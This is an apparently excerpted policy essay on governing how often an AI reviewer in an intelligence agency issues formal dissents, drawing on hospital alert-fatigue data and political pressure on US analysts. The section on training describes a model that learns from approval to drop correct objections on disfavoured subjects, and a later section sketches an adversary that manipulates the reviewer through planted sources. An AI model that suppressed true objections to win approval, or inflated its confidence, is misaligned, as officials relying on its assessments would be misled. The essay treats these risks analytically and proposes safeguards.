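Ray and colleagues argue that alarm fatigue should affect all types of alert alike, whereas a poor response to one type suggests that people misjudge its relevance or that it is badly designed. This supports the distinction between the first two rows.

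The agency can safely send more dissents if the experiments show that borderline dissents correct enough errors to be worth sending, and that readers who receive more of them respond as well as before. A high acceptance rate is weaker evidence that the analyst dissents too rarely, because readers may be accepting everything.

Nine formal dissents a month are too few for these limits to work, so somebody should read each dissent and the official's answer in full.

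### One quarter of figures

Suppose the system sends drafters 220 notes a month from January to March, and the drafters accept half of the sound notes and a tenth of the mistaken ones. In May the agency also starts sending them notes that used to stay in the log, on low-stakes subjects such as cabinet reshuffles. These notes are right as often as the others, so the change seems harmless. Each month a panel grades 100 notes chosen at random.

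| Month | Notes sent | Sound notes among the 100 | Sound notes accepted | Mistaken notes accepted | Typical reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 220 | 39 | 19 (49%) | 6 | 6 minutes |
| May | 310 | 40 | 13 (33%) | 6 | 4 minutes |
| June | 360 | 39 | 11 (28%) | 6 | 3 minutes |

Precision held at about 39%, but the response to sound notes was below the 34% limit in both May and June. When the results are scaled up to all the notes, drafters corrected an estimated 42 errors in April and 40 in June, although the system sent 64% more notes in June. They also made an estimated 22 sound judgments worse in June, up from 13.

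The type of error corrected also changed. In April, all 42 corrections concerned subjects with moderate or higher stakes. In June, only 24 of the 40 did, assuming drafters responded equally to all subjects. On that assumption, the agency made 18 fewer important corrections and about 16 more minor ones.

Before concluding that the volume of notes caused the drop, the agency should check whether drafters had more papers to write in May, whether new staff had arrived and whether the response had fallen on every subject. If nothing else explains the drop, it should put the low-stakes notes back in the log. Retraining the system would be a mistake, because the notes are as good as before, even though the share of all notes that drafters accept fell from 25% to 17%. Lowering the thresholds to make up for the lost corrections would make the problem worse.

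The agency could start by withdrawing the low-stakes notes from a random half of the drafting teams in July. If the response recovers in those teams and stays low in the others, the volume of notes was the cause, and the agency should withdraw them from the remaining teams too. If the response stays low in every team, there may be another cause, or drafters who have stopped trusting the notes may need longer to start reading them again. In either case, the low-stakes notes should stay in the log rather than go to drafters, because they take up drafters' time and correct little that matters.

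## How the rate drifts or is pushed, and who may change it

In that example the agency itself increased the number of notes, so it could undo the change. A dissent rate can also change when nobody has adjusted the thresholds, or because somebody wants fewer dissents on one subject.

### Training and updates

Developers often improve a model by rewarding answers that people like. If an agency counted each accepted note as a success, training would make its AI reviewer object less often on subjects where drafters reject notes regardless of merit. Suppose 40 of the 220 monthly notes cast doubt on a policy the leadership favours, and drafters accept only two of those, compared with 54 of the other 180. If the system stops sending the 40, about 16 correct objections are lost, but the monthly figures look slightly better because its acceptance rate rises from 25% to 30% and its precision stays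 at 39%.

Training can change the system's estimates as well as what it sends, so disagreements may disappear from the log too. The sign is a drop in disagreements on one subject, at every tier, when the drafts on it are no more accurate than before. The agency can check by planting errors in a fixed set of drafts, half of which would please officials, and comparing the share of errors the system catches in each half after each round of training. It should reward the system for outcomes and panel grades instead of acceptance. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a similar warning from OpenAI's rules for its models, that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where people most need its abilities.

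An update to the model can change the rate immediately. Suppose a new version is exactly as accurate as the old one but states 90% confidence where the old one stated 85%. The agency's correction subtracts 2.20 from the log odds, which turned 85% into 39% but turns 90% into 50%. A high-stakes dissent, such as one about a coup, needs a 46% chance of being right, so all 66 high-stakes disagreements a month would now qualify, as well as the 22 with very high stakes, even though none is more likely to be right than before.

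When a model update shifts the dissent rate, dissents jump on all subjects on the day of the update. To prevent this, the agency should run the new version alongside the old one, without registering its dissents, and fit a new correction before switching. Last year's questions are a poor basis for that correction because the new version may have seen the answers in training. Until outcomes arrive for newer questions, the agency can set the correction so that both versions dissent about equally often.

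### Drafters and adversaries

Answering a note takes time, so drafters may start wording their judgments to avoid one. This is easy to do because the system measures disagreement from the nearest edge of the draft's range. Suppose a drafter thinks a coup has a 10% chance and the system puts it at 35%. If she writes "very unlikely" (5–20%), which fits her estimate, they disagree. She can avoid this by writing "unlikely" (20–45%), but officials then get a less informative paper.

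An agency would notice drafters using the middle terms more and making fewer judgments that anyone can check. More cautious wording could be an improvement if the drafters had been overconfident, and Brier scores would show whether it was. If the true chance is 10%, a forecast of 10% has an expected score of 0.09, and a forecast of 32%, near the middle of "unlikely", has a worse expected score of 0.14. The agency could also have drafters record a numerical probability, as the Canadian analysts did, before the system reads the draft.

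A foreign intelligence service might provoke dissents on purpose. If it planted false reports of troop movements in local media, the system might object to every reassuring judgment about that border until officials stopped reading its objections. The service could then move real troops. This attack is hypothetical, but Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI now lists manipulation by third parties among its main sources of risk.

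A burst of disagreements that depend on a few new sources would be a sign that an adversary is manipulating the system. The system should repeat each assessment without those sources. If only three of 40 disagreements remain, the other 37 amount to one disagreement about whether the sources are genuine, and someone who can investigate the sources should do so. Muting the whole subject would be a mistake, because the adversary may want that.

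### When silence looks like agreement

Officials who see no dissent may assume that the system checked the paper and agreed with it. Doctors could make the same mistake about a drug order when their software gives no alert. *Differences, Opportunities, and Strategies in Drug Alert Optimization* (Saiyed, Davis and Kaelber, 2019) cites a survey of American hospitals whose software missed up to 39% of potentially harmful drug orders and gave no alert for 13% of potentially fatal ones.

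In the running example, the absence of a note or dissent is only weak evidence that a judgment is right. Officials see 28 notes and nine formal dissents a month, so about 1,963 judgments reach them unmarked. About 145 of these are wrong, either because the system made the same mistake as the drafter or because it recorded its objection only in the log. Another 13 were sound until drafters made them worse, which brings the total to 158. An unmarked judgment therefore has an 8% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% before the system read anything.

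The agency will know it has this problem when briefers start citing the lack of a dissent as support for a judgment. Each paper could list the judgments the system assessed and those it couldn't assess properly because it lacked restricted reports, and state how often judgments without a dissent have proved wrong.

### Raising the bar for one subject

An official who dislikes the system's dissents can suppress them by raising the threshold, without deleting any. Under the earlier table, changing a subject's rating from very high stakes to moderate raises the confidence required for a dissent from 30% to 80%. Requiring more resolved cases before the system may dissent on that subject would work just as well.

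A higher threshold for dissent on one subject is hard to see in the totals. Suppose three of the nine formal dissents in a typical month concern one country, and somebody raises the threshold for that country until they stop. The total falls to six, but if dissents arrive independently, chance alone would produce six or fewer in about one month in five. Counts by subject would show the change much more clearly. A country that usually draws nine dissents a quarter would draw none by chance in about one quarter in 8,000.

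Officials could also abuse the threshold by lowering it. Someone who wanted to discredit a particular judgment could let the system object to it on weak grounds every time it appeared.

### Pressure on American analysts in 2025 and 2026

A 2025 case in the United States shows why it matters who controls the threshold. Early that year, the White House asked the National Intelligence Council whether Venezuela's government had directed a criminal gang, Tren de Aragua, to invade the United States. A finding that it had would have supported the administration's use of a 1798 law to deport Venezuelans. Curlee, who relayed the request as a White House official, writes that the Council concluded it had not. The chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, pressed the Council's acting chair to "rethink" the finding, and he refused. Gabbard fired the Council's top two officials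 in May, as The Honest Broker's *The Politicization of Intelligence* (2025) also reports.

The CIA ombudsman for analytic integrity's annual staff survey shows a significant rise in the number worried about political influence on analysis since President Trump returned to office, according to an Atlantic article quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026). The survey is voluntary and its results are unpublished, so the size of the increase is unclear.

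Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty* observed that the administration had removed senior people and reorganised offices without changing the related laws. Changing one number in an AI system's settings would attract far less attention than a firing.

Dissent can also decline because there are fewer joint papers to dissent from. Banco and Landay (2026), in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, report that the CIA stopped co-authoring the Council's assessments in 2025, amid tension with Gabbard's office, and has only recently resumed on some of them. This reduced the number of papers that combine the agencies' views, so anyone counting dissents should also count the papers.

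### The case for letting managers limit dissent

The people who answer for an intelligence product also need to be able to correct it and to stop a reviewer that wastes readers' time. In February 2026 CIA director John Ratcliffe ordered the agency to retract or substantially revise 19 reports that he considered biased, saying it had "a responsibility to correct the record". According to the CIA (2026), the President's Intelligence Advisory Board identified the 19 after reviewing hundreds of reports from the past decade, and an internal review agreed that they fell below the agency's standards.

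Critics doubt that this was the real reason. According to an article in Lawfare, one of the retracted reports, on women in violent white extremist movements, fitted the first Trump administration's counterterrorism priorities. Curlee also criticizes the retractions, but she accepts that another Ratcliffe review, of the 2016 assessment of Russian election interference, found real problems, such as a rushed timetable. The two sides can see the same decision as either censorship or quality control. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Intelligence Community's Politicization* describes a similar split over military education, where critics see political suppression and the administration sees the removal of "woke" dishonesty.

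Hospital data support letting managers adjust the bar for a single subject. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions at one teaching hospital. Doctors overrode 88.2% of them, and pharmacists recommended a change after only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. Almost half of the alerts concerned one pairing of blood thinners, so fixing a single rule could have removed many unhelpful alerts. If an AI reviewer had a comparable flaw in its assessments of one country, a ban on changing the bar for that country alone would leave the flaw in place.

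### Who should control the settings

The office that drafts the papers knows the subjects best and has to deal with the noise, but it would be setting the threshold for criticism of its own work. An ombudsman has less of a stake in the drafts. But Curlee objects that the intelligence community's ombudsman sits inside ODNI and reports through the chain of command that may be applying the pressure. She wants Congress to give the post an inspector general's protections and a direct line to the oversight committees. Even then, an ombudsman who set the thresholds would have to hear complaints about them.

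Hospitals usually put a committee in charge of alerts. Patient Safety Solutions' *ECRI Partnership Whitepaper on Alert Fatigue* (2021) describes how staff flooded the organisers of one hospital's first computerised ordering system with ideas for alerts in 2007. A committee drawn from several professions vetted each idea. It then checked at set intervals how often each alert triggered and how often doctors accepted it, and interviewed doctors about whether the alert was useful or intrusive.

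Saiyed and colleagues describe how two health systems, MetroHealth in Ohio and CaroMont Health in North Carolina, changed their drug alerts. At both, a team of doctors, pharmacists and computer specialists studied the alerts, and a pharmacy and therapeutics committee made the final decisions. CaroMont began by turning every type of alert on to see which were most common. It found, for instance, that nearly every order for two drugs triggered an alert because the hospital's standard doses differed from those in the drug database. It turned those alerts off, along with several whole categories, and the total fell from 58 to 51 alerts per 100 orders.

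MetroHealth focused on dose alerts. Among other changes, it raised the limit for a single dose to 125% of the previous maximum and adjusted the settings for 22 drugs. Saiyed and colleagues report that dose alerts fell from 12% of all drug alerts to about 3%. By their own counts, though, the final share was about 9%, and the 3 appears to be the number of dose alerts per 100 orders. After the changes, MetroHealth had about 39 alerts of all kinds per 100 orders.

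These reductions are modest. Doctors overrode more than 90% of medication alerts, and Saiyed and colleagues didn't measure whether the changes affected that figure. A 2026 review, *Deterministic and stochastic interventions in reducing drug–drug interactions in inappropriate prescribing*, takes their work to suggest that choosing thresholds matters as much as having an accurate database, but the results can't show that. Local control also doesn't lead hospitals to the same settings. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (2026) found very different alert and override rates at hospitals that used the pumps' safety software about equally often.

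An intelligence agency shouldn't copy CaroMont's decision to turn off some alerts for drug combinations in its standard order sets. The hospital did this because pharmacists and doctors had already approved those combinations. The equivalent would be to exempt judgments from the AI's formal disagreement once they had passed coordination, but the mistaken judgments in the 2002 Iraq estimate had passed coordination too.

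A committee is still the best of these options if its members don't all depend on the same director. It could include a reader of the papers, a statistician and someone from the inspector general's office. The drafting office would propose changes, the committee would decide, and the ombudsman would hear complaints. The drafting office should also be able to pause a malfunctioning system for, say, three days, but only the committee could extend the pause.

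### What developers want from a model that disagrees

An agency would probably build its reviewer on a commercial model whose developer has already trained it to handle disagreement in a certain way. OpenAI updated its rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for models that use good judgment but stay faithful to human intent and oversight. In Mowshowitz's reading, a model should warn people who are making a mistake and then let them make it. It should also flag its disagreements with decisions, support attempts to correct it or shut it down, and not get round a prohibition by delegating the task. The German site KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

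Anthropic's rules are similar. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a bug fixed in a way that the company's model, Claude, thinks is wrong. Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix the bug the user's way. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, quotes a passage saying that if Claude declines part of a task, it should be open about that, as a "transparent conscientious objector", and not secretly do worse work.

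Under either set of rules, a reviewer whose threshold goes up should state any objection to the change and then comply. It shouldn't inflate its confidence to meet the new threshold or tell an official that it agrees with a draft when it doesn't. But these rules won't protect dissent from an agency that wants less of it, because they leave the agency in charge. They also may not apply in full, since Askell and colleagues wrote the constitution for general-access models and say that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

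### Safeguards both sides could accept

Whoever changes a threshold should first sign a written reason. The reason can be short, as *Prescription reporting with immediate medication utilization mapping (PRIMUM)* shows. In a silent trial of alerts about risky prescriptions, one trigger flagged patients who requested a refill with more than 30% of their current supply left. It applied to about 17% of prescriptions. The team found that many of these patients were renewing at a scheduled appointment, so it judged 30% too low and changed it. Curlee wants Congress to require agencies to write a rationale whenever they recall a report and send it to the intelligence committees. The CIA gave public reasons for its 19 retractions, so its leaders might accept a similar duty for thresholds.

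The same rule should apply to every subject. The committee could set a higher threshold for dissent wherever the system's record was poor, as with the blood thinners, but never because of the conclusion the dissents supported. Managers could still limit poorly founded dissents, and critics could check the record behind each change.

The agency should also publish the number of disagreements at each tier. The intelligence agencies' inspector general already publishes similar counts without revealing what the submissions contain. For the six months to March 2026, it reported 1,177 new hotline contacts, including 318 complaints and seven "urgent concern" submissions (IC OIG, 2026). Counts by subject may have to stay secret, but the congressional committees could receive them on dates fixed by law. Fixed dates matter because, as Banco and Landay report, Gabbard's office briefly stopped sending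 intelligence reports to lawmakers in June 2025 and again in January 2026, after her team had accused lawmakers of leaking.

Curlee concedes that reforms, which would include these safeguards, may not restrain an administration willing to bend the law. The safeguards would at least produce evidence of whether a change was justified, provided that the agency keeps scoring the disagreements that a higher bar holds back. Suppose a manager, citing noise, raises the bar for one country from 30% to 80%, and this keeps 40 disagreements from becoming formal dissents over the next year. If only four prove right, the manager had a good case. If 20 do, officials missed dissents they should have seen, whatever the manager's motive.
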